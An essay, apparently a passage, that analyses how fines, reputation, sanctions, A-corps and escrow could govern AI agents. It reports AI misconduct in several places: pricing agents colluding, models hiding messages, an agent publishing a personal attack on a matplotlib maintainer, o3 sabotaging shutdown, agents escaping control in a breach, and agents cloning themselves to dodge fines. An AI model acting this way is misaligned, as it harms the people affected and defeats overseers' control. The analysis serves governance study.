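A penalty used in training works differently, although the resulting behaviour can look the same. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) describes an experiment by Chica and colleagues on simple pricing programs that use *Q-learning*. Each program keeps a table of the estimated value of each price in a given situation and updates it after every round. Without intervention, the programs learned to keep prices high together. Chica and colleagues then subtracted a penalty during the update whenever a program's price rose above the market average. Larger penalties reduced collusion more, and a large enough penalty almost eliminated it.

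Suppose a high price earns 12 and a normal price earns 10. A penalty of 5 reduces the high price's earnings to 7, and the program switches to the normal price as its table comes to reflect this. It needs no information about the penalty beforehand. After enough rounds, though, the table is effectively a forecast of what each price will earn after any penalty, so training and deterrence are hard to tell apart in a program this simple.

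The line between correction and deterrence is clearer in a language model, where a negative reward alters the weights. A model trained this way may avoid collusion even in a market without fines, because training made collusion less likely. That would be a successful correction, but it would not show whether the model responds to threats. Chica's programs were also far simpler than the agents that companies now use, so the experiment supports the method but does not show how well it would work on those agents.

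### Sanctions that a platform could impose

Many agents from different companies may soon trade or work together on shared platforms, and the platform owners would need a way to deal with offenders. Idowu and colleagues sort the possible sanctions into three groups.

*Reward sanctions* lower an agent's score when the platform detects collusion. The penalty can also cover the last few steps, so that an agent is punished for arrangements it made earlier. With a language model, the platform can reject an answer and demand another under stricter conditions, or lower the agent's public trust score so that it gets fewer valuable deals.

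*Capability sanctions* take away communication channels, tools or access to shared memory, or limit how far ahead the agent can plan. *Participation sanctions* restrict whom the agent can deal with. A platform might confine it to a few partners under close monitoring, exclude it for a fixed period, or ban it permanently.

Reward sanctions work only if an agent learns or looks ahead, while the other sanctions can stop an agent that does neither. One measure can also weaken another. Erasing an agent's memory may make it harder for the agent to collude, but the agent may also forget why the platform punished it.

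Idowu and colleagues concede that the platform will often struggle to identify the culprit. If two pricing agents raise their prices on the same morning, they may be colluding, or they may both have noticed a rise in fuel costs. Language models can also hide messages to each other in ordinary text. A developer might escape a bad record by releasing a slightly altered copy of the agent. If sanctions are too harsh, agents may also avoid useful cooperation, because detection programs are poor at distinguishing it from collusion.

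Another of their proposals borrows from cartel law, under which the first firm to confess can escape punishment. The truck maker MAN avoided a fine of about 1.2 billion euros by revealing a European cartel. On a platform, the first agent to report a collusive pattern and hand over its logs would keep its earnings, and agents that reported later would benefit less. This could break up collusion that no outsider had spotted. But immunity attracts only an agent that already takes the penalty into account, so the proposal cannot make up for a penalty that agents ignore.

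### One agent on the ladder

*Deliberative Curation* (Johnson, 2026) proposes a more detailed system for a knowledge base that AI agents write and review together. Its penalties get heavier with repeated violations, an idea from Elinor Ostrom's research on how communities manage shared resources such as fisheries.

If an agent that reviews entries on kitchen appliances votes against every entry that favours one brand, the system would first try to work out whether the agent is broken. Random errors, such as badly formatted or duplicate entries, suggest a fault and call for quarantine, in which the agent's votes count for less and its own entries go to the back of the queue, but nothing goes on its record. If nobody repairs the agent in time, the ordinary penalties apply.

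This agent's votes follow a pattern, so it receives a warning. The warning goes on a record that the agent and its operator can consult, and ignorance of the record is no defence. If the biased votes continue, the system limits how much the agent can do in a given time. It then suspends privileges, which would stop this agent from reviewing. At the higher levels the system also notifies the operator, who can pause the agent, correct its instructions and restart it. If the operator does nothing and the violations continue, the system eventually bans the agent. Serious abuse, such as coordinating votes with other agents, moves an agent through these stages faster than a poor entry does.

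Meanwhile, the agent has also been losing influence through its reputation score. Every agent's score starts at 1 ÷ 2, rises with good outcomes and falls with bad ones. After 18 good outcomes, the score is 19 ÷ 20, or 0.95. Ten votes on the losing side then lower it to 19 ÷ 30, or about 0.63, ignoring the slow fading of old evidence. Because votes are weighted partly by reputation, the agent does less damage even before anyone sanctions it.

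That may be why Johnson could not show that the ladder of sanctions works. He simulated 100 agents over 500 rounds, with 30 runs in a moderately hostile setting and 30 in a very hostile one. No agent collected enough violations for even the lowest sanction, and switching the sanctions off did not change the results. Either the reputation scores had already dealt with the offenders, or the thresholds were too lenient. The agents were also simple programs with fixed behaviour, such as honest, lazy or malicious, not language models. Johnson acknowledges these limitations and keeps the ladder because similar arrangements have worked among people. The market experiment is better evidence for graduated penalties, because its warnings and fines were part of a system that measurably reduced collusion.

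### The same fine for an agent that forgets

Johnson expects the same ladder of penalties to affect agents differently. The prospect of heavier penalties can deter if an agent keeps a memory or has an operator who pays attention. If an agent starts every task from scratch and nobody is watching its record, the ladder can only contain the damage.

On a hypothetical platform, a shortcut earns an agent 10 extra points per round. The platform checks half of all rounds and fines any agent it catches taking the shortcut 30 points, so the expected fine is 15 points. Two agents join without knowing about the checks or the fine. Both take the shortcut in the first round, are caught, and receive a notice explaining the rules.

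One agent saves the notice and reads it before each later round. It compares 10 points with 15 and stops cheating. The other agent keeps nothing, so it sees the same 10 points every time and cheats in all ten rounds. On average it is caught between five and six times, and it loses about 165 points in fines while gaining 100 from cheating. It would keep cheating even if the fine were raised to 300 points, which would ruin its score.

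A ban after the third detection would remove the forgetful agent in about the fifth round, on average, preventing roughly half of its violations without deterring any. An operator who saw the fines and rewrote the agent's instructions could stop the cheating sooner, but then the operator would be responding to the penalty, rather than the agent.

The platform's operator can also make up for an agent's lack of memory by showing it the notice before every round. The agent then has the same information as one that remembers the sanction, and the same reason to stop. The notices in the simulated market worked in a similar way. A status record that the agent has to look up is less reliable, because an agent with no memory of a sanction has little reason to check. Memory therefore matters for deterrence mainly because it brings the penalty into the agent's next decision, and the operator can often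 do that without changing the agent.

Penalties won't deter an agent, even one with memory, if it doesn't value what it stands to lose. Developers could build agents that care about their own money or freedom, but *Governing AI Agents* (2025), like DeBardeleben, warns that such agents might resist shutdown. It adds that an agent that valued its own funds might put them before its user's interests. For most purposes, it is safer to tie the penalty to the agent's existing task, as the market experiment did with profit.

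### Disapproval from other agents

People also discipline each other without fines or bans. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, November 2026), a paper on legal infrastructure for AI agents, retells a story about the BaMbuti, who hunt in the Ituri forest in central Africa. A hunter called Cephu set his net in front of everyone else's to catch the game first. The others took back the meat, and for several hours nobody would speak to him. A youth refused him a chair. That night he joined the singing and was one of the group again.

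AI agents could sanction an offending agent by refusing to work with it or by recording their disapproval. Models trained on human writing might well respond, since that writing is full of people who care what others think. But Blycha and colleagues say it is unknown whether such signals change an agent's later conduct. They suggest testing this in simulations and expect that the answer may depend on the agents' positions. An agent that directs others might respond differently from a peer at another company. A sub-agent that exists only for one task may stop running before a sanction could affect what it does.

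Blycha and colleagues are similarly cautious about formal penalties. Like DeBardeleben, they observe that the consequences fall on people, and they add that developers do not systematically retrain models on the legal consequences of what their agents did. They conclude that a sanction imposed after the event has "no demonstrated effect" on the agent's next act. That is too strong for simulated markets, where agents were told of their penalties every round, but it is reasonable for agents working in ordinary companies. Blycha and colleagues therefore base their own design on prevention rather than deterrence. Software checks each act against the agent's legal authority before it happens and blocks it if necessary. It also keeps a record that researchers could later use to measure whether refusals and penalties changed what the agent did next.

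The Hugging Face breach suggests that such effects are hard to measure. Some agents refused to join the attack, but it went ahead, and nobody can tell how many more would have joined if none had refused.

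## Fining an AI-run company, and the problem of which AI to sanction

In February 2026, an AI agent proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used Python charting library. After the project rejected the change, the agent wrote and published a personal attack on Scott Shambaugh, one of the library's maintainers. For over a week, nobody could identify the person running the agent.

The agent ran on OpenClaw, open-source software that people can install on their computers. It had a blog and accounts on GitHub and X, where it passed for human and called itself "a scientific coding specialist". OpenClaw's default instructions encourage this with the line "You're not a chatbot. You're becoming someone." Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw took the agent's side, mainly in discussions that linked to its blog rather than to his own account of events. The agent posted an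 apology but immediately kept submitting code to other projects.

Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026), in *No One to Blame*, argue that some arrangements of people, software and institutions make accountability impossible because nobody can both explain the conduct and bear the consequences. They identified 20 conditions that produce this result, based on 15 academic papers and 27 interviews with engineers, lawyers and researchers who work on AI. They found 17 of these conditions in three public sources about the agent software OpenClaw. Hundreds of people had contributed to the software, its licence disclaimed all liability, and nobody had a central switch to turn the agents off.

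New rules could change most of these conditions, but Nguyen and colleagues think one is permanent, because AI systems cannot understand, experience or internalise a consequence. They argue that, as a matter of logic, a sanction on such an actor has "no substrate on which to act". If they are right, the law can only move liability to people, regardless of fault, or keep AI systems out of situations where the problem arises.

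The interviews show that this view is common among people who build AI systems, but not that it is correct. One engineering manager said he could not imagine how a sanction would work, since nobody can put an algorithm in jail. Several interviewees gave no reason for their claim that AI systems cannot be sanctioned, while none of the 15 papers made that claim without one. Nguyen and colleagues also cite the OpenClaw agent's behaviour after its apology as evidence that it could not learn from consequences. But the agent had faced hardly any, since nobody had taken legal action and it could still submit code elsewhere. The episode therefore does not show what it would have done if it had lost something as a result of the attack.

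In *How to Count AIs*, the legal scholars Yonathan Arbel and Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein take the opposite view. They define an agent as anything that behaves in ways that tend to bring about particular results and adjusts when something gets in its way. On this definition, a fine can deter an agent whether or not it feels anything. Fines reduced collusion in the simulated market, which gives this view some support.

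They also think that holding people liable will not be enough. An agent's owner may be dead, abroad or penniless, and even a careful owner cannot check every decision, because people use agents to avoid that work. They compare this to a Walmart employee who goes on a murderous rampage. It would be perverse if the law could hold only Walmart liable, because the employee knows his plans and can prevent the murders by not committing them. The comparison is weaker for software because a developer can retrain a model, which Walmart cannot do with an employee's character. But a developer can correct only the faults it knows about, and an agent working alone for weeks will make many decisions that nobody reviews.

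### Thin and thick identity

A court has to know which AI agent to fine. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib imagine a household in 2030 that asks its AI assistant to speed up a slow internet connection. The assistant makes 17 copies of itself, consults another company's models and sends out cheap open-source agents to examine nearby routers. Three months later the FBI arrives because the home network has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. The open-source agents no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the agent that approved the connection.

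*Thin identity* connects an act to the human behind it. Banks do something similar when they check customers' identities so that investigators can trace a suspicious payment to a person. Shambaugh lacked this information when the post about him appeared.

*Thick identity* connects an act to a lasting agent with coherent goals. A court needs only thin identity to fine the owner, but a fine meant to deter the AI itself has to fall on whatever has the goals that led to the harm.

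Arbel, Goldstein and Salib use identical twins, Anna and Betty, to explain the difficulty. Suppose that Anna gets the blame whenever either of them misbehaves, and that Betty does not care what happens to Anna. Punishing Anna will never deter Betty, so the law has to tell them apart. Suppose instead that each twin is happy as long as one of them gets what she wants. Anna will gladly confess to Betty's crimes and give Betty her savings before a court can take them. In that case the law has to treat the twins as one agent and punish both.

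It is hard to know whether copies of an AI agent share a goal or each pursue their own. If each of the 17 copies pursues only its own part of the job, a fine on one doesn't affect the other 16. If they all pursue a faster connection for the household, one copy can take the blame while the rest carry on. Which case applies may depend on a small difference in the goals that training and instructions have produced. An agent loses little when a copy takes over if its goal is for the user to get help, but it loses everything if its goal is to provide that help itself.

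Experiments by the research group Palisade, which *How to Count AIs* cites, offer weak evidence that the survival of a copy affects some models' behaviour more than others'. OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a mechanism for shutting it down in 79 of the first 100 trials. It resisted less when the instructions referred to shutting down "the machine" instead of "yourself". Models that already resisted did so somewhat more often when the instructions added that this was the only copy and would never run again. The evidence is weak because changing a few words can affect a model's behaviour for many reasons.

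Other features of AI agents make thick identity even harder to establish. An agent may run for only a few seconds and stop long before a court hears the case. One that lasts for years may have new weights, new instructions and a different memory by the end. Agents built on several companies' models can work closely together for one purpose, while two copies of the same model can work against each other. Observing agents doesn't reliably show which ones share a goal, since agents with different goals can behave alike.

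### How an algorithmic corporation would work

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib propose avoiding these questions by creating the *algorithmic corporation*, or A-corp, a company that people own and AI agents run. No legislature has created this kind of company, although Wyoming and Tennessee already recognise software-governed organisations. Suppose the firm that tidies its customers' databases sets up an A-corp to do the work.

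The firm first enters the company in a public register and names itself as the owner. If it later sells the company, the sale takes effect only once it is registered. The company gets a unique number and can hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued in its own name. The firm puts money into the company for the agents to spend on computing time and anything else they need.

The firm then gives a secret digital key to one AI agent, the manager. Whatever the manager signs with this key counts as an act of the company. The manager can issue limited permits to other agents, so that one may read a customer's records, another may delete test data, and a third may spend up to $100. Before letting an agent in, the customer's system checks its permit against the register and refuses anything the permit does not cover. This check takes a fraction of a second. The system does not need to check whether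 the agent is the same one it dealt with yesterday. Websites and banks already rely on similar technology.

If an agent with a valid permit deletes a live database, the customer can trace the signatures back to the company and its owner, which solves the problem of thin identity. The company cannot argue that a subordinate exceeded its instructions, because the law recognises nobody below the company. A court can order the company to pay, which takes money the agents need for their work.

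Thick identity is supposed to develop by itself, through incentives. Whatever its goals, the manager needs the company's money and computing time to pursue them. If it gives the full key to an agent with other goals, that agent may spend the money on those goals or lose it in lawsuits, and the manager has no legal way to get it back. So a competent manager will share full control only with agents it has good reason to think have the same goals. It can still use others for limited tasks. A manager told to book a flight to Istanbul might let an agent that prefers Copenhagen look up taxis to the airport, but would not let it buy the tickets.

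Managers will sometimes misjudge this. If two agents with conflicting goals both hold the full key, each has a reason to spend the company's money before the other does. The company soon runs out of money, cannot buy computing time and stops operating. The companies that survive will therefore tend to be those whose controlling agents pursue the same goals. Each will behave like one agent with stable goals, so a fine will set back those goals even if nobody has inspected the models or counted the copies.

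Such a fine would be an external sanction, because it reduces the value of the owner's company, and also an internal one, because it reduces what the AI managers can spend. The internal sanction depends on the owner leaving money in the company. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib concede that an owner whose agents want something different might withdraw everything and close the company. They suggest that owners of profitable companies may prefer to pay their agents a sort of salary by letting them use some of the money for their own purposes. But it is hard to see why a firm that wants tidy databases would want an agent with its own purposes. It would be more natural for such a firm to give the manager a budget for the job and let fines reduce that budget.

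The argument from selection is also weaker than it seems. Selection favours companies whose agents work well together, including those whose agents work together to hide what they do. It also requires some companies to fail, and some of those will harm people as they fail. Nobody has yet tested whether present AI agents would guard their keys as the theory predicts.

### When a fine is too small or reaches the wrong agent

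Deterrence requires the expected penalty to exceed the gain. For AI-run companies the condition needs two more terms:

gain < chance of the penalty × chance that it reaches an agent with the same goals × amount the court can collect.

Suppose a company would gain 100 by breaking a rule, the chance of a penalty is 0.5 and the fine is 300. The table shows how the expected loss changes when the fine sometimes reaches the wrong agent, or when a court can seize only 120 from the company.

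| Does the fine reach an agent with the same goals? | Amount the court can collect | Expected loss | Enough to deter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 300 | 0.5 × 300 = 150 | Yes |
| Half the time | 300 | 0.5 × 0.5 × 300 = 75 | No |
| Always | 120 | 0.5 × 120 = 60 | No |
| Half the time | 120 | 0.5 × 0.5 × 120 = 30 | No |

A court can compensate for a low chance of detection by raising the fine. In the second row, any fine above 400 would deter the company, as long as the company could pay it. In the third row, a larger fine makes no difference, because the court would collect only 120 even if it ordered the company to pay a million. Deterrence would then require a chance of detection above 83 per cent, or a company with more than 200 to lose.

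The expected loss also depends on what happens to the profit. If the company keeps the 100 it gained, the court can collect 220, and the expected loss rises to 110, which is just enough. If the owner withdraws the profit as it comes in, and the AI managers count money paid to the owner as success, the expected loss stays at 60.

A company close to bankruptcy is even harder to deter. If it has only 10 left, its expected loss is at most 5, and a gain of 100 might save it.

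### Starting again under a new number

Some company directors escape their debts by closing a company and opening a very similar one, known as a phoenix company. In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025), Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues warn that an AI agent could do the same by cloning itself and obtaining new credentials. This would be faster and cheaper for a program than for a person, who would need a new face and new acquaintances.

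A fine can never cost the managers more than abandoning the company would. Suppose that abandoning it means leaving 20 behind for the court and spending 30 to set up a new company. Being caught then costs them at most 50, however large the fine is, and if the chance of being caught is 0.5, their expected loss is at most 25.

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib reply that registering and funding new companies is expensive, and that a business split into many pieces is awkward to run. AT&T, for example, has not set up millions of subsidiaries to deal with its customers. A copy that leaves the company also starts without money, unless the original gives it some. A copy that joins no company will struggle to buy computing time, because sellers prefer customers they can sue.

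These points are reasonable for an economy in which almost every agent belongs to a registered company. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib accept that a voluntary scheme would not achieve this, because a pedestrian hit by an AI-driven vehicle never chose to deal with it, and a money launderer would rather not know whom he is dealing with. They would eventually require AI agents that take significant actions in the economy to register, and businesses to check that the agents have done so. A business that failed to check could share liability for any harm.

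Even so, an agent may be able to steal what it cannot buy. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did not pay for their access. A person with no money could also agree to be the registered owner of a hundred companies for a small fee. *How to Count AIs* lists criminal evasion through switching identities among the objections it will answer, but does not answer it.

American law already lets creditors undo transfers that put property out of their reach, so a court could follow money from the old company to the new one. It would have more trouble with the model's weights, memory and customer lists, because the managers can copy these without making the old company poorer. A better rule would make the new company pay the old one's fines whenever the same agents or the same owner control both companies. But to apply that rule to the agents, the court would have to decide whether they are the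 same agents, which is the question the A-corp was designed to avoid.

### Owners who leave the company poor

Under the usual rule of limited liability, an owner who puts $1,000 into a company can lose only that $1,000, even if the company's agents do $1 million in damage. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib would keep this rule for A-corps, partly because it gives people a reason to register their agents. They also think it is pointless and unfair to make people pay for harm they could not have prevented.

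Arbel, Goldstein and Salib rely on existing exceptions to limited liability to deal with abuse. Courts can "pierce the veil" and make owners pay personally if a company had too little money for its business, or if the owners mixed its funds with their own or used it as a cover for fraud. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib want courts to do this readily with A-corps. An owner who ordered the wrongdoing would be liable anyway, as would anyone who built the agent carelessly. Customers may also refuse to deal with a company that could not pay for its mistakes. If these measures failed, a legislature could abolish limited liability for A-corps.

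These answers would make many owners more careful, but because they work by threatening the owner, they help least when the owner has disappeared or has no money, which was one of the reasons for sanctioning the AI. Caution in the market does not protect strangers either. Shambaugh, for example, could not have checked a company's accounts before its agent attacked him.

A legal minimum for the company's own funds would be more reliable. In the example with a gain of 100 and an even chance of detection, the minimum would have to be more than 200. For real agents, a regulator would have to estimate both figures in advance and would often get them wrong. Even a rough minimum is better than none, though, since a company with no money is almost impossible to deter.

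### Something to lose

DeBardeleben's warning that an agent with something to lose may hide its faults or resist shutdown also applies to A-corps. He accepts that a future system with a lasting interest in its own operation or reputation might respond to penalties much as people do. He does not think most present systems have such an interest, because a language model often has no memory of earlier calls unless developers provide it. He thinks penalties could deter an agent with such an interest only if they were reliable and gave it no new reason to evade control, which he calls a demanding condition.

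A company's incentive to hide a violation grows with the fine. If hiding it cuts the chance of a penalty from 0.5 to 0.1, it saves the company 120 on average when the fine is 300 and 240 when the fine is 600. So if a regulator doubles the fine to make up for poor detection, the company can profitably spend twice as much on avoiding detection.

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib do not answer DeBardeleben directly but address a similar worry, the "treacherous turn", in which an AI system behaves well only until it is powerful enough to stop doing so. They argue that capable agents will try to acquire money and computing power anyway, because both are useful for almost any goal. Without A-corps, they would do this out of sight, whereas a court can see what a registered company owns and confiscate it. An agent that can make steady, lawful profits also has less to gain by going rogue, and other A-corps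 that benefit from orderly trade would have a reason to help stop a rogue one. The methods A-corps develop for monitoring their subordinate agents could also help people monitor A-corps.

The first of these replies is the best. Like the simulated market, an A-corp ties the penalty to goals that the agent already has, so nobody needs to build in a drive for self-preservation. Even an agent with a simple task has a reason to avoid being switched off because, as the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". The agent would have that reason without the company, but the company provides money that the agent could use to avoid being switched off.

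The idea that other A-corps would help is more speculative. Many of them would run on the same few models and might share the same faults. One A-corp might let a competitor's misconduct pass, as the AI judge did when it sided with the saboteur in Anthropic's experiments.

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib also answer the criticism that they treat machines as people. They say they are only predicting behaviour, and that "want" is shorthand for what an agent tends to bring about. This is a fair answer as long as the predictions come true, which only experiments can show. They respond to the fear that A-corps would end up owning much of the economy by arguing that someone will receive the profits of automation anyway, quite possibly a few AI companies, and that voters could tax A-corps or limit their size according to their record.

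Limiting agents' size would also make them easier to sanction. Leibo and colleagues point out that an agent could become as hard to do without as a bank that is too big to fail, for instance if it directed payments or ran an important supply chain. A government would hesitate to suspend such an agent or fine it into bankruptcy, and a well-informed agent could factor that in.

### Arresting a ship and holding money in escrow

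An A-corp must have a human owner, so A-corps do not help when an AI agent has no owner. Leibo and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, describe an AI system that earns enough to pay for its own servers and is still running years after its owner's death. If it causes harm, the victim has nobody to sue. They regard legal personhood as a set of rights and duties that a society can grant or impose separately. For example, a legislature could make an AI system liable to sanctions without giving it a vote or deciding whether it is conscious.

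Their model is maritime law. When a ship causes damage, the authorities can arrest it, and the victim can sue the ship itself. If the owners do not appear and settle the claim, the court can sell the ship or its cargo and pay the victim from the proceeds. The law does not require the ship to be conscious. Owners were often abroad or hidden behind a chain of companies, while the ship was in the harbour. Under a similar rule for AI, a court could seize an agent's operating funds or arrest its core software.

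Arresting a ship works because the owner wants it back and does not have another one exactly like it. Seizing one copy of an agent's software achieves very little if other copies are running elsewhere. The court would also get less from selling the copy, because an agent that has manipulated a market will probably do it again for its next owner, while a ship that has rammed a pier is still useful. The court would do better to take things that the agent cannot copy. Leibo and colleagues suggest that every agent should need a registered title to operate in the economy, and that a court could seize the title.

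Another proposal is to set money aside in advance. In ancient Rome, a slave owner could give a slave a fund to trade with, called the *peculium*, and the owner was liable only up to the value of the fund. A "digital *peculium*" would be either money held in escrow by a third party or an insurance policy that covers the damage an agent might do.

Escrow addresses the problem of a company too poor to pay its fine. If a third party holds 300, the owner cannot withdraw it and the agent cannot move it to a successor. The expected loss in the earlier example goes back to 150, provided that losing the deposit sets back the agent's goals. If it does not, the victim still gets the money, so the scheme is useful even if Nguyen and colleagues are right that a sanction cannot affect a machine. This is a considerable advantage over the other proposals.

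The disadvantage is that a firm with 1,000 agents would have to set aside 300,000, although most of the agents would never harm anyone. If 1 agent in 100 caused a loss of 300 each year, insurance could cover the same risk for 3 per agent plus the insurer's expenses. But when the insurer pays for the damage, neither the agent nor the owner loses much, so the policy deters misconduct only if the premium rises afterwards. The insurer then needs to know whether an agent applying for a policy is a copy of one with a bad record.

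Leibo and colleagues suggest spreading the sanction when it is unclear which agent is to blame. Agents would be allowed to operate only within a registered network, where each has supervisors and peers. The agent that did the harm would face the heaviest penalty. Its supervisors might lose some of their capacity, its peers might go on probation, and new agents from the same source would get closer checks. This resembles punishing both twins, and it is sensible if the agents share goals or weights. If they do not, it penalises agents that could have done nothing about the harm, and the people who depend on them lose a service for no good reason.

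### Dogs, foxes and wolves

A computer science professor whom Nguyen and colleagues interviewed said that someone bitten by a dog sues the owner, not the dog. Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* describes a scheme for AI that Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center have developed from that comparison. The scheme sorts AI systems as medieval English law sorted animals, by how dangerous they are and whether anyone controls them.

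An AI system that poses little risk and has a clear owner is like a Pomeranian. One example is New York City's MyCity chatbot, which told business owners in 2024 that they could take a share of their workers' tips and serve cheese that a rat had nibbled. The city is responsible for correcting such mistakes and compensating anyone they harm. A dangerous system with a clear owner, such as one that decides which emergency patients to treat first, is like a pit bull. The owner is still liable, but the system needs stricter rules.

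Systems without an owner are foxes if they pose little risk and wolves if they are dangerous. An open-source language model that thousands of people have copied and altered is a fox, which the law would mostly tolerate unless its creator had been malicious or extremely careless. A wolf might be a network of agents that earns its own money and creates new agents. Weinstock and his colleagues want regulation to keep such agents away from anything dangerous, but not necessarily to exterminate them, as medieval England set out to do with its wolves.

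Weinstock suggests liability like a corporation's for agents that nobody can trace to a person, an idea close to the A-corp. He also proposes industry-funded insurance pools and government compensation funds, which would help victims without requiring anyone to find the right agent. But a common fund charges careful developers for the harm that careless ones do, so it needs to recover the money from the responsible company whenever it can find one.

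The scheme's main merit is that it sanctions the AI itself only when there is no owner to hold liable. Such cases should be less common than the talk of "wolves", or ownerless AIs, suggests. Harvard Magazine presents the Hugging Face breach as one version of the wolf scenario, but the agents that escaped control in that case belonged to OpenAI, which could afford to pay.

Weinstock would also give high-risk agents digital "dog tags" showing who owns them and what they are allowed to do. The agents that most need tags are the least likely to carry them, so the tags will work only if websites and businesses turn away untagged agents, as they would have to do with unregistered A-corps. The rule would also have to cover agents that seem harmless. Before the OpenClaw agent attacked Shambaugh, it was only offering to improve charting software, so a regulator would probably have classed it as a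 fox. If GitHub had refused code from untagged agents, Shambaugh could have found out on the first day whom to complain to.
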